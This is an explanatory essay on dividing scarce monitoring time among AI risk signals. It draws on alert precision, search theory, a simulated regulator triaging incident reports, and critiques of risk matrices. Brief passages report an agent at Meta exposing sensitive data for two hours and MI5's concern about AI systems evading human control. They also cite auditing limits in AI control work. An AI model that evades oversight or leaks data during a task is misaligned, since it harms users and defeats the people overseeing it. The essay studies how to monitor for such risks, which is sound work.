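# How to allocate scarce monitoring attention across AI risk signals

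## More warning signs than people to check them

Monitoring for AI risk means watching AI systems, and the people who build and use them, for evidence of existing or future harm. A *signal* is any observation that may bear on whether a system is dangerous, such as a test result, an entry in a computer log, a complaint from a member of the public or a news story. Most signals turn out to mean nothing, but a few matter a great deal, and a person often needs some time to tell which.

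That time is scarce because AI developers, regulators, independent testers and intelligence analysts can all receive more signals than their staff can check. They therefore practise *triage*, checking some signals now, leaving some for later and never looking at the rest. Their *capacity* is the amount of checking they can do in a given period, usually measured in analyst hours. An analyst who spends an hour on one signal cannot spend it on another, so choosing how to divide those hours is a decision about risk, even when nobody treats it as one.

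### Who watches and what they see

Developers can observe their models more closely than anyone else. A company that trains a model and also runs it for customers can record what users type, what the model answers and, for some models, the written reasoning that comes before the answer. It can also record what its *agents* do. Agents are models that use tools to edit files, run code or make payments with little human direction. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act directly on files, code or money grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Actions therefore make up more of what developers need to check, and a mistaken action can do damage before anyone reads about it.

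Some developers don't have a full record of how their models are used. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer of a model from its host, whose servers run it, and from the application provider, whose product the public uses. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. The French company Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts and that other firms can build into their own products, so other companies hold the usage data even though Mistral knows the model best. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can run it on their own hardware, and there may be no central record to check.

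Outside evaluators see test results. The main state evaluator in the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, tests AI systems for safety problems, including behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate. Evaluators can test a model in situations that few customers would create. But Stein and colleagues argue that information from before release cannot fully predict harm afterwards, because harm depends on which tools people connect to a model and what they use it for. They also note that the British and American institutes obtained early access to models through voluntary agreements, and that such agreements may skew the evidence towards the companies most willing to share it.

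Regulators see complaints, the documents that companies must produce and any other evidence the law lets them demand. Civil-society groups run incident databases, public catalogues of harms and near-misses, but they compile them from public sources and so miss any harm that nobody made public. Intelligence agencies can draw on secret sources. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included AI systems that might evade human control in his annual account of threats. He described this as a possible future danger that GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about.

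Combining these groups' records can reveal a problem that none of them could see alone. Stein and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applications. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, but if usage data showed that many employers relied on the same few systems, a regulator would have reason to suspect that the same bias was keeping the same people out of many jobs. Linking records also takes staff time that is needed for other work.

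### What UK regulators told Parliament

On 4 February 2026, three British regulators described their capacity to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Neither the members nor the witnesses had yet had a chance to correct the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator, gave the bleakest account. The commission's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year. Meanwhile, the commission had taken on new work, such as gender pay gap reporting. Asked about bias in AI, she said the commission was limited more by its capacity than by its powers. It can demand the data behind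 a system that appears to discriminate, but it needs staff who are free to examine the data.

Stephenson also said that a consultation on the commission's code of practice drew more than 50,000 responses, against about 500 for the previous draft. The subject was equality law, not AI, but staff likewise had more material than they could readily check. They used AI software to group the responses by theme, then reviewed the groups. Without the software, Stephenson said, the job would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds.

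The other two witnesses did not describe a freeze. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said his office could always do more with more resources, and that its job was to put what it had where it would have the most impact. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said the pace of change was the biggest challenge and that Ofcom had the resources to meet it, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 online services fall under the Online Safety Act, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist. The ratio is crude, since most services will never need close attention and other staff work on them too, but it shows that even a regulator that says it has enough resources must leave most services unexamined most of the time.

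Only one of the three regulators at the hearing said it was short of money, but all three have to choose what to check. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found in September that no single body coordinated their work on it. An hour of work at the EHRC might do more good than an hour at Ofcom, or less, but no one has the task of comparing them.

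Private firms have a similar problem. Srikumar and Nguyen write that companies currently choose what to monitor in their agents according to engineering budgets, not the level of risk. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They also point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of the staff in monitoring centres report burnout. Better engineering can reduce some of the load. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for one set of automatic safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavy one only on what the light check flagged. The work of human review is harder to reduce. If a bank's agent turns down a customer, a reviewer who knows banking has to decide whether that was a defensible judgement or discrimination.

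### Ten dangerous sessions in ten million

A program can scan every session and mark the suspicious ones. Each marked session is an *alert*, a signal that a person or program has selected for further checking. An invented example shows why there may still be more alerts than people can check.

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million sessions, of which 10 are truly dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of everything examined that is a real problem, is one in a million. Suppose also that the scanning program is good. Its *recall*, the share of real problems that produce an alert, is 90%, so it catches 9 of the 10. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that produce an alert, is only 0.1%, but with almost 10 million harmless sessions that still means about 10,000 false alarms. The analysts receive roughly 10,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. *Precision*, the share of alerts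 that are real problems, is therefore about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. At 20 minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years for one full-time analyst.

Better recall would hardly help. If the program caught all 10 dangerous sessions, precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%, and reviewers would have one more alert to read. But cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would leave about 1,000 false alerts and about 340 hours of reading.

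Computer security researchers have known about this problem for a long time. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector misses nothing, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are real. Axelsson believed, without experimental evidence, that a guard facing so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore the alarm. If he was right, poor precision not only wastes time but also causes real alerts to go unread.

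Precision is also easy to overstate. The detector from the invented example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half of the sessions are dangerous, even though its recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does, so scores that depend on precision reveal little about how a monitor will perform in practice. A buyer who sees only the benchmark score may hire far too few reviewers.

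Dangerous sessions are also hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. In the invented example, a counting program that wrongly labelled one harmless session in 100,000 as dangerous would add 100 false cases to the 10 real ones, and the developer would think the problem was eleven times as common as it is.

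Stephenson described a real case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in which HMRC, the British tax authority, tried to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the people had not permanently left. Precision was therefore at most 37%, about 400 times that of the invented detector, but most of the alerts were still wrong. HMRC had used travel data as a *proxy* for emigration, meaning an easily measured quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. The data were misleading when someone came home over the Irish land border or never took the flight.

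A monitoring team usually sets its false-alarm rate according to how many alerts it can read. In the invented example, a team with 500 hours can read 1,500 alerts, so it has to set its program to a false-alarm rate of about 0.015% and accept whatever recall that allows. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) formalises this as choosing the alarm threshold t that maximises recall, R₁(t), while keeping the false-alarm rate, R₀(t), at or below a fixed budget α. In a second version, the team replaces the fixed budget with a benefit b for detection and a cost c for false alarms, and maximises bR₁(t) − cR₀(t) − C, where C is the cost of running the monitor.

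In deployment, people may be unable to review even a share of sessions that looks small in the laboratory. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which human auditors could examine 2% of an AI system's recorded runs. At that rate, 10 million sessions would require 200,000 reviews, or nearly 67,000 hours of work at about 20 minutes each.

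### Where the next hour should go

Both versions of the formula concern a single alarm. A regulator or developer has to choose among many sources at once: logs, test reports, complaints, news. For that choice the useful quantity is the harm that one more hour of checking can be expected to prevent. It has three parts:

value of the next hour = p × Δd × h

Here p is the chance that a problem exists, Δd is the chance that the extra hour leads someone to find it in time when they would otherwise have missed it, and h is the harm that a response would then avert. The next hour should go wherever p × Δd × h is largest. One can judge any monitoring programme afterwards by the same rule, checking whether the people in charge moved their hours towards the largest product or towards something else, such as the loudest complaint or the data that were easiest to collect.

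People most often forget the middle term, Δd. Another hour spent on an alarming signal about a grave subject can still add nothing if three analysts are already working on it or the answer will come too late. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. A reviewer who read the agent's logs the next morning could have learned something for next time, but Δd was zero for the two hours of exposure that had already happened.

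The last term, h, is the harm averted, which can be far smaller than the harm threatened. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring together with intervention, and holds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. It warns that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom, for example, had no power over misleading but legal content, except where it harms children in ways that the Online Safety Act covers. If Ofcom analysts spent an hour finding an AI-generated falsehood that was spreading widely, h for that hour would still be close to zero. The European Union has rules on false information, so a regulator there might avert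 real harm with the same hour.

A signal that nobody can act on therefore deserves little attention, but still some. Someone may be able to pass it to a body that has the power to respond. If no such body exists, a legislature would need a documented record of harms before creating one. Stephenson observed that live facial recognition came into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. For much of that time, an hour spent gathering evidence in the early years would have produced almost no value, but the evidence might have been quite valuable if it had led to earlier regulation.

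### Why double the stake does not earn double the time

The rule concerns the *next* hour because an hour's value depends on how many have already been spent. Reviewers find whatever is obvious on the first pass through a set of logs, and by the fiftieth they are mostly rereading what someone has already checked.

A branch of mathematics deals with exactly this. It began during the Second World War, when, as *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) recounts, a research group in the US Navy needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, traces the theory to papers that Koopman published in 1946 and 1956. The searcher has a limited amount of effort and a set of beliefs about where the target may be, and wants to divide the effort so as to have the best chance of finding it.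 In the standard model, if the target really is in a given place, the chance of having found it after x hours there is

1 − e^(−kx)

where k measures how easy the target is to find in that place. Each further hour then catches the same fraction of what the earlier hours missed. With k = 0.1 the first hour gives a 9.5% chance of detection. Ten hours give 63%, and the eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points. After twenty hours the chance is 86%, and the next hour adds only 1.3 points.

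Suppose now that an analyst has 40 hours to divide between two sources, and that k is 0.1 for both. The stake of a source is p × h, the chance that it holds a problem times the harm a response would avert, and the two stakes are 10 and 5. An hour on the first source is initially worth twice an hour on the second, so the analyst starts with the first. Each additional hour there is worth less, and after x hours, when 10e^(−0.1x) has fallen to 5, an hour on either source is worth the same. This happens at x = ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9 hours, and the analyst should split the remaining 33.1 hours equally. The first source, with twice the stake, therefore gets about 1.4 times as much time as the second, or about 23.5 hours compared with 16.5.

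| Division of the 40 hours | First source | Second source | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the first | 40 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 12.97 |
| In proportion to the stakes | 26.7 | 13.3 | 12.99 |
| Best division | 23.5 | 16.5 | 13.09 |

The figures in the last column are close together, except the first. With 40 hours, the best split gains the analyst less than 1% over an equal one, while ignoring the second source loses a quarter of what the hours could have achieved. With only 10 hours, the best split is 8.5 for the first source and 1.5 for the second, and ignoring the second would lose less than 2%. So whether it is a mistake to leave a source unread depends on how much time the analyst has, as well as on the stakes.

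Ease of detection (k) matters as much as the stake in deciding where to begin, because the first hour spent on a source is worth roughly the stake times k. A source with a stake of 10 and a k of 0.01, where problems are very hard to see, should be checked after one with a stake of 5 and a k of 0.1. If nobody recorded the logs, k is zero and no number of hours will help until someone starts recording them.

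### When the probabilities are guesses

All of this needs numbers that hardly anyone has for new dangers. Insurers can count past house fires to estimate how often they happen, but nobody can do the same for humans losing control of an advanced AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing describes the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents as highly uncertain, with experts divided on whether the risk will ever become significant. Even for ordinary computer break-ins, Axelsson conceded that the probabilities in his calculation were "presently subjective". A critic may fairly say that multiplying three guesses produces another guess that looks more precise than it is.

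But anyone who divides up hours has to guess at the stakes, and writing the guess down lets colleagues dispute it. In the example with two sources, one can work out the guess from the division of hours. An analyst who spends 20 hours on each source is acting as though the stakes were equal. One who spends 30 and 10 is acting as though the first stake were about 7 times the second (e², since the gap is 20 hours and k is 0.1). One who spends all 40 hours on the first source could be right only if its stake were at least 55 times as large, and few people who leave a source unread would defend a figure like that.

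This does not make the guesses any better, and the effect of a bad guess again depends on capacity. Suppose the analyst has the stakes reversed, so that the source assigned a stake of 10 really has 5 and the other has 10. With 40 hours, the analyst would avert about 4% less harm than with the correct division. With 10 hours, the analyst would avert a third less. An analyst who has so little time and distrusts the guesses has a reason to split the hours more evenly than the formula recommends. Equal shares would avert only 8% less harm than the formula's division if the guesses were right, and could not do badly if they were reversed.

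Search theorists face a similar problem. A search plan is optimal only relative to the searchers' beliefs about where the target is, and *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* treats it as an unsolved problem to find a plan that maximises the true chance of detection at every moment. Searchers for a lost ship know that the ship exists, but people who monitor AI may not have thought of the danger that matters. If so, they will spend no time on it, however carefully they weigh the others.

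## A simulated regulator that can handle half its reports

Reports from other people can alert a regulator to dangers it hasn't thought of. The number of reports depends partly on the law. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some people want the duty to cover every incident and near-miss, which could add to the authorities' workload, particularly if a person has to review each report. It also lists as an open problem whether everyone should sort reports by the same method.

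Regulators can't easily compare rules for choosing which reports to handle, since they can handle each real report only once. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) therefore compared four rules in a computer simulation. The simulated regulator receives reports about general-purpose AI models, can do about half the work they require, and follows one of the four rules to choose among them.

### Forty-two reports a month

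The reports come from three sources. Community reports stand for what ordinary users post on sites such as Reddit and Discord. Crowdsourced reports come from challenges and competitions that reward people for finding faults. Expert reports come from specialist groups, such as those that write tests of whether a model knows how to make weapons. The monthly numbers vary randomly around averages of 25 community reports, 12 crowdsourced reports and 5 expert reports.

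Each report carries three numbers. Its *supervision cost* is the work needed to assess it and deal with it. Its *accessibility*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily someone could exploit the weakness. Its *potential damage* has no particular unit. The researchers drew all three from probability distributions that differ by source:

| Source | Reports per month | Average cost | Average accessibility | Damage scale |
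|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 8.8 | 0.50 | 150 |
| Expert | 5 | 25.7 | 0.29 | 250 |

Damage follows a Pareto distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. If the three distributions differ only in scale, which multiplies every value, the average damage is 2.5 times as high for an expert report as for a community one. An expert report also takes five times as much work to handle. Expert reports make up 12% of the total but about 35% of the handling work.

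A report's subject also depends on its source. In the simulation, 30% of community reports are about privacy and none are about security or AI alignment (whether a system's behaviour matches human values and goals). Experts never report on privacy, and 15% of their reports are about alignment, which is fewer than one a month.

The regulator spends three months observing how much work arrives in an average month. For the next year, it can handle half that amount each month, or roughly 180 units of work. The researchers set capacity below the workload to mimic the backlogs of European data protection authorities, which have had more complaints than they could handle.

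### Four ways to choose

Under the first policy, the regulator takes reports in the order they arrive. Under the second, it draws them at random. The other two use a *priority score*, a number for ranking reports, which the researchers defined as

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The highest-priority policy favours reports with the largest scores. The diversity policy first multiplies each score by a factor that depends on what the regulator has already selected, so that a report on a neglected subject can beat a slightly higher-scoring one on a familiar subject.

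The researchers ran each policy 100 times. The table shows the average work required and the average potential damage for the reports that the regulator handled. The last column, damage addressed per unit of work, is the second average divided by the first.

| Policy | Average cost | Average damage | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 21 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 25 |
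| Highest priority | 11.18 | 559 | 50 |
| Diversity | 9.67 | 458 | 47 |

The highest-priority policy addresses about three times as much damage per report as first come, first served. But it selects reports that take more work, so the regulator handles fewer of them, and the advantage per unit of work falls to about 2.4 times. That is still a large gain from changing only the order of work.

The gap between the two scoring policies changes more. The diversity policy is 18% worse per report but only 5% worse per unit of work, and a difference that small may be due to chance. Random choice and first come, first served both ignore damage, so their averages should be about the same, yet they differ by 13%. A few reports with very high damage can shift the averages that much. Under the highest-priority policy, one report in a hundred had damage above 6,200. On these numbers, a regulator could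 cover a wider range of subjects and do almost as well per unit of work.

Some evidence from real queues suggests that order matters this much. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) used past records of software flaws to estimate the effect of fixing the most severe ones first with no extra staff. Critical flaws would have waited 227 fewer days at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla, two organisations that produce free software, though nobody tried the new order in practice.

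### What the assumptions had already decided

The simulation's assumptions partly determined its result. The researchers assumed that expert reports describe more damaging problems, then measured each policy by the damage of the reports it handled. Any policy that favours experts will do well on that measure. It will also appear to focus more on alignment, because only experts can report on it.

Average damage also leaves out accessibility, which the priority score includes. Multiplying average accessibility by the damage scale gives 71 for community reports, 75 for crowdsourced ones and 71 for expert ones. If the damage distributions differ only in scale, the three sources are therefore almost equally important on average, because the experts' more damaging problems are harder to exploit. Community reports are well ahead once time is taken into account, and an hour spent on them would address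 about five times as much expected harm as an hour spent on expert reports. The highest-priority policy still gave experts extra weight in the runs, presumably because it selects extreme reports regardless of each source's average.

This means that a real regulator can't use the simulation to decide whom to listen to. It doesn't mean that regulators should ignore experts, because the parameters are assumptions, and someone who thinks an alignment failure could be a million times worse than a privacy breach would choose a very different damage scale.

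The simulation also assumes that every report is true and every response succeeds. When the regulator handles an expert report about a serious weakness, the developer patches the model or tightens its filters. In terms of the rule p × Δd × h, the problem certainly exists, the hour certainly leads to a remedy, and only the harm varies. Real regulators would spend many of their hours on false alarms, and some sources would probably produce more of them than others. A source whose reports are quick to handle but mistaken nine times in ten is a worse use of time than the table suggests.

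### What the logarithm does

The researchers took a logarithm so that extreme values would not dominate the score. If the regulator works down a list from the highest score, the logarithm doesn't change the order, because a report with a larger product of accessibility and damage always has a larger logarithm. But it can cause serious errors when someone adds scores together.

The formula for the highest-priority policy selects the set of reports with the largest total score among those the regulator has time to handle. Suppose the regulator has three hours left. It can handle three reports that take an hour each, with a product of 100 each, or one report that takes all three hours, with a product of 10,000. Each small report scores about 4.6, for a total of 13.8, and the large one scores 9.2. The formula therefore selects the three small reports, although the large one carries 33 times as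 much expected harm as the three combined.

Working down the list avoids this mistake but makes another, because it ignores how many hours each report takes. If the three small reports had an expected harm of 6,000 units each, each would still score lower than the large one (8.7 against 9.2), and the regulator would spend all three hours on the large report. It would address 10,000 units of expected harm when it could have addressed 18,000. Dividing expected harm by the hours needed gives the right answer in both cases.

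| Rule for spending three hours | Harm addressed if small reports are 100 each | Harm addressed if small reports are 6,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total score | 300 | 18,000 |
| Highest score first | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most expected harm per hour | 10,000 | 18,000 |

The published averages suggest that the simulated regulator worked down a ranked list of reports. Scores vary far less than costs, so a regulator that maximised the total score would mostly choose low-cost reports. Its average cost would be below the 8.60 of first come, first served, but the simulated regulator's average was 11.18.

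The logarithm also distorts the diversity policy, which multiplies scores by a factor. Suppose the factor for a familiar subject is one half. A report on a familiar subject with a product of 10,000 then scores 4.6, the same as a report on a new subject with a product of 100. Halving the score therefore has the same effect as reducing the expected harm by 99%.

There is a reasonable argument for reducing extreme values. A damage estimate of 10,000 is more likely to be a wild overestimate than one of 100, and a regulator that took every such figure literally would spend its time on whoever made the most frightening claims. But it would be better to lower doubtful estimates by judging how likely each claim is to be true, because the logarithm shrinks a well-documented catastrophe just as much as a speculative one.

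### Ranking by harm per hour in practice

Ranking by harm per hour is an old idea in the study of queues. If each waiting job does harm at a steady rate c and a worker finishes such jobs at a rate μ, the worker should always take the job with the largest c × μ. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) note in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that this *cμ-rule* is optimal when harm grows in proportion to waiting time. Social media companies, which employ tens of thousands of people to review posts, already use something similar. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a review system that ranks posts by combining how many people will probably see them, how severe the violation would be and how long the review will take.

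The rule can fail when nobody yet knows how much harm a job will do. Gocmen and colleagues give an example with one reviewer who can check one post per period. Each period, one text post and one video arrive. The text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, after which half of the videos stop spreading and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. The video ranks first on both present harm and expected future harm, so the reviewer never reaches the texts, and each text does its full 10 units of harm. A reviewer who leaves each new video for one period can see which ones have stopped spreading and ignore them. Every video then does 3 units of harm, but the reviewer has time to check half of the texts, so the harm per period falls from 10 to about 8.

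Simulations tested a ranking method based on this idea, using the real viewing histories of YouTube videos and invented probabilities that each one broke the rules. The method reduced views of violating material by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods, which means reviewers could have achieved the same protection with 11% to 20% fewer hours. The simulated AI regulator did not face the choice of whether to wait, because it knew a report's damage on arrival and that damage never changed. A real regulator might do well to wait a day on some reports, provided that the harm in the meantime would be small and it would learn something from the extra day.

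Errors in sorting matter too. In content moderation, a program often guesses what kind of violation a post contains, and a simple ranking treats that guess as fact. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, propose weighting the harm by how often each guess is right. For example, suppose that severe reports do 1,000 units of harm and mild ones 10, and that 30% of the reports marked severe really are severe, along with 5% of those marked mild. If every mark were correct, reports marked severe would deserve 100 times as much priority. With the weighting, the average harm is 307 units for reports marked severe and 59.5 for those marked mild, a ratio of about five. A report marked mild should therefore go first if it takes a tenth as long to check.

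### When ignored people report less

The second part of the simulation lets the regulator's choices affect what happens next. Each source has an incentive level, I, which starts to rise if the regulator handles a larger share of its reports than the source expects and falls if the share is smaller:

next month's I = I + γ(π − β)I

Here π is the share handled, β the share expected and γ the speed of adjustment. The researchers kept I between 0.5 and 1.5, so an ignored source becomes less active but never stops entirely.

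If β is 50% and γ is 0.2, which are invented values, a source with 20% of its reports handled loses 6% of its incentive each month and reaches the lower limit in about a year. A source with 80% handled gains 6% a month and reaches the upper limit in seven months. If reports rise and fall with incentive, once both limits are reached the community would send 12.5 reports a month, down from 25, and the experts 7.5, up from 5. At the original average cost, those expert reports would require more than 190 units of work a month. That exceeds the regulator's entire capacity, so a regulator that kept putting experts first would have almost no time for anyone else.

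Each report the regulator handles also makes that type of risk less common, while a type that gets too little attention gradually returns. In the published run, expert incentives rose while the other two fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but content moderation and user experience problems came back.

A real regulator that received fewer complaints could easily conclude that the public had fewer problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) examines this difficulty in American city hotlines for complaints about things like damaged streets. When one neighbourhood sends fewer complaints than another, the count alone can't show whether it has fewer problems or reports fewer of them. The study found that reporting rates varied with neighbourhoods' social and economic status, even after allowing for differences between the incidents.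 A regulator that set its priorities by counting complaints would mistake under-reporting for a lack of problems year after year, because it would learn only about the places where people still complained.

There is some evidence for the assumption that people give up when nobody responds. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto studied nearly 400,000 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website that passes complaints about potholes and broken streetlights to local councils. People whose first problem was fixed were 57% more likely to submit a second report. The fixes may not explain all of this difference, since a competent council might both fix more potholes and have more engaged residents.

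An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, gives firmer evidence. In *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019) worked with the city government to recruit residents to report on rubbish collection by text message. They chose some at random to hear how the city was using their reports, which it acted on through weekly plans. Over several months, this increased useful reporting among the earliest recruits but mainly produced more low-quality reports among more recent ones. So responding to people can keep reports coming in, as the simulation assumes, but it can also create more low-value work, which the simulation leaves out.

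Hospitals have a related problem. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on England's National Health Service, identifies lack of feedback as a significant barrier to reporting. In one survey it covers, only 28% of staff who had reported an incident heard what action followed, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

These people all sent their reports to an authority and hoped for an answer, unlike many of the sources in the AI simulation. Someone who posts a strange ChatGPT answer on Reddit is probably not waiting for a regulator to reply, and researchers publish tests of dangerous knowledge for many reasons besides official attention. The feedback would probably be weaker for them than for someone who fills in a complaint form.

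### The test on ChatGPT conversations

The researchers then applied their method to the 152,296 conversations labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and April 2024. The conversations had no costs or damages attached, so the researchers calculated these from the scores given by Detoxify, a program that rates text for insults, threats, sexual content and similar features. Potential damage was 500 times the highest score, and cost was five times the sum of the scores, with a minimum of 1. Accessibility was the number of exchanges divided by ten, with a maximum of 1, on the theory that a long conversation shows a weakness that people can easily exploit again.

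As in the simulation, the highest-priority policy dealt with the high-scoring conversations early, while first come, first served spread them over the whole period. The researchers regard this as validation, and it does show that the method can run on a large body of real text. But sorting conversations by a score always puts high scores first, whatever the score measures. The early conversations were also bound to have high calculated costs, because the researchers calculated cost and damage from the same toxicity scores.

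The test also doesn't show that the score picks out harmful conversations. A ten-exchange argument full of insults, with a top toxicity score of 0.95, would have a priority of about 6.2, very near the maximum. A polite request for help with something dangerous might have a toxicity of 0.02 and a priority of 0.7, if it appeared among the toxic conversations at all. The researchers also classified a conversation as a security risk if its severe-toxicity score was above 0.7, but such a score may show only that someone was very rude. The theory about length may also be wrong, because a user who needs ten attempts may have found a weakness that is hard to exploit.

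WildChat doesn't have separate community, crowdsourced and expert reports, so it can't be used to test the claims about which sources a regulator neglects. It can't be used to test the feedback model either, because the people in the conversations weren't reporting anything and never learned how a simulated regulator had ranked them. The run also continued until the backlog was empty, so both policies handled every conversation, whereas the regulator in the main simulation had to leave some reports unhandled. In a second test, on 10,165 entries from the ToxicChat dataset, the average priority of handled cases rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on that dataset's scale, a fairly modest gain. This test has the same limits.

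To test the policies properly, a regulator would need reports whose outcomes someone later investigated, including a sample of those each policy would have ignored.

### Sorting risks into four boxes

Many organisations prefer a grid to a formula. A recent example appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led for this China-based international body. It places each situation on two scales. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together they give four responses:

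| Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Localised | Act quickly to contain the harm |
| Lower | Widespread, building up slowly | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Assess before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

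The grid's clear advantage over the priority score is that it distinguishes between kinds of response. Slow changes in employment and a wave of voice-cloning fraud might have the same score but need different work from different people. The grid also requires no invented numbers. Its designers describe the judgements as qualitative and set no thresholds for either scale.

Without thresholds, though, two careful analysts can put the same risk in different boxes. The grid also doesn't rank reports within a box, so a regulator with 300 reports marked urgent and severe still has to decide which to read first. It doesn't account for the resources needed to check each report. And it counts a risk as more urgent when there is less time to intervene, which is right only while there is still time to act.

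*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues more generally against grids that rate risks by how often they happen and how bad they are. Cox showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, or even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He concluded that the categories can't be a sound basis for dividing up resources.

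The reversals are easiest to see in a two-by-two grid that *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) takes from Cox's paper. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the true risk is frequency times severity. The grid rates a risk low if it is low on both scales and medium if it is high on only one. Now suppose that more severe problems are rarer, with the two numbers always adding up to 0.9. A problem with 0.45 on each scale is rated low and has a true risk of about 0.20. One with a severity of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.1 is rated medium and has a true risk of 0.08. Every medium-rated problem in this example has a lower true risk than every low-rated one, so an analyst would rank them better by tossing a coin than by using the grid.

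The example depends on severe problems being rare, which is often true. Cebrian and colleagues also assume this in their simulation, where the most damaging reports come from the source with the lowest average accessibility. The World Internet Conference's grid differs slightly from the kind Cox analysed, because urgency combines frequency with other factors. His proof doesn't apply directly, but the danger is similar whenever a regulator reads the boxes as a ranking.

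Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections spread by donated blood in Canada. Severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The grid put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 into the same low category, as Cox had warned, but it did not rank any of the twelve the wrong way round. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the general pattern. They advised using grids to inform decisions but not to drive them. A regulator could follow this advice by using the boxes to decide which team should handle a report, and estimates of harm per hour to decide which report that team should open first.

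## October 1973: how one assumption decided which warnings counted

To rank reports by harm per hour, someone has to estimate how likely each danger is. If a mistaken assumption makes that estimate far too low, every warning about the danger will also rank too low. Israeli military intelligence made this mistake in 1973. Its analysts had reports from spies, intercepted messages and aerial photographs that pointed to an attack, but on 5 October they still rated the probability of war as "low". At 2 p.m. the next day, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai desert and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from them in 1967. Israel eventually halted both invasions and gained the advantage, but 2,656 Israelis died.

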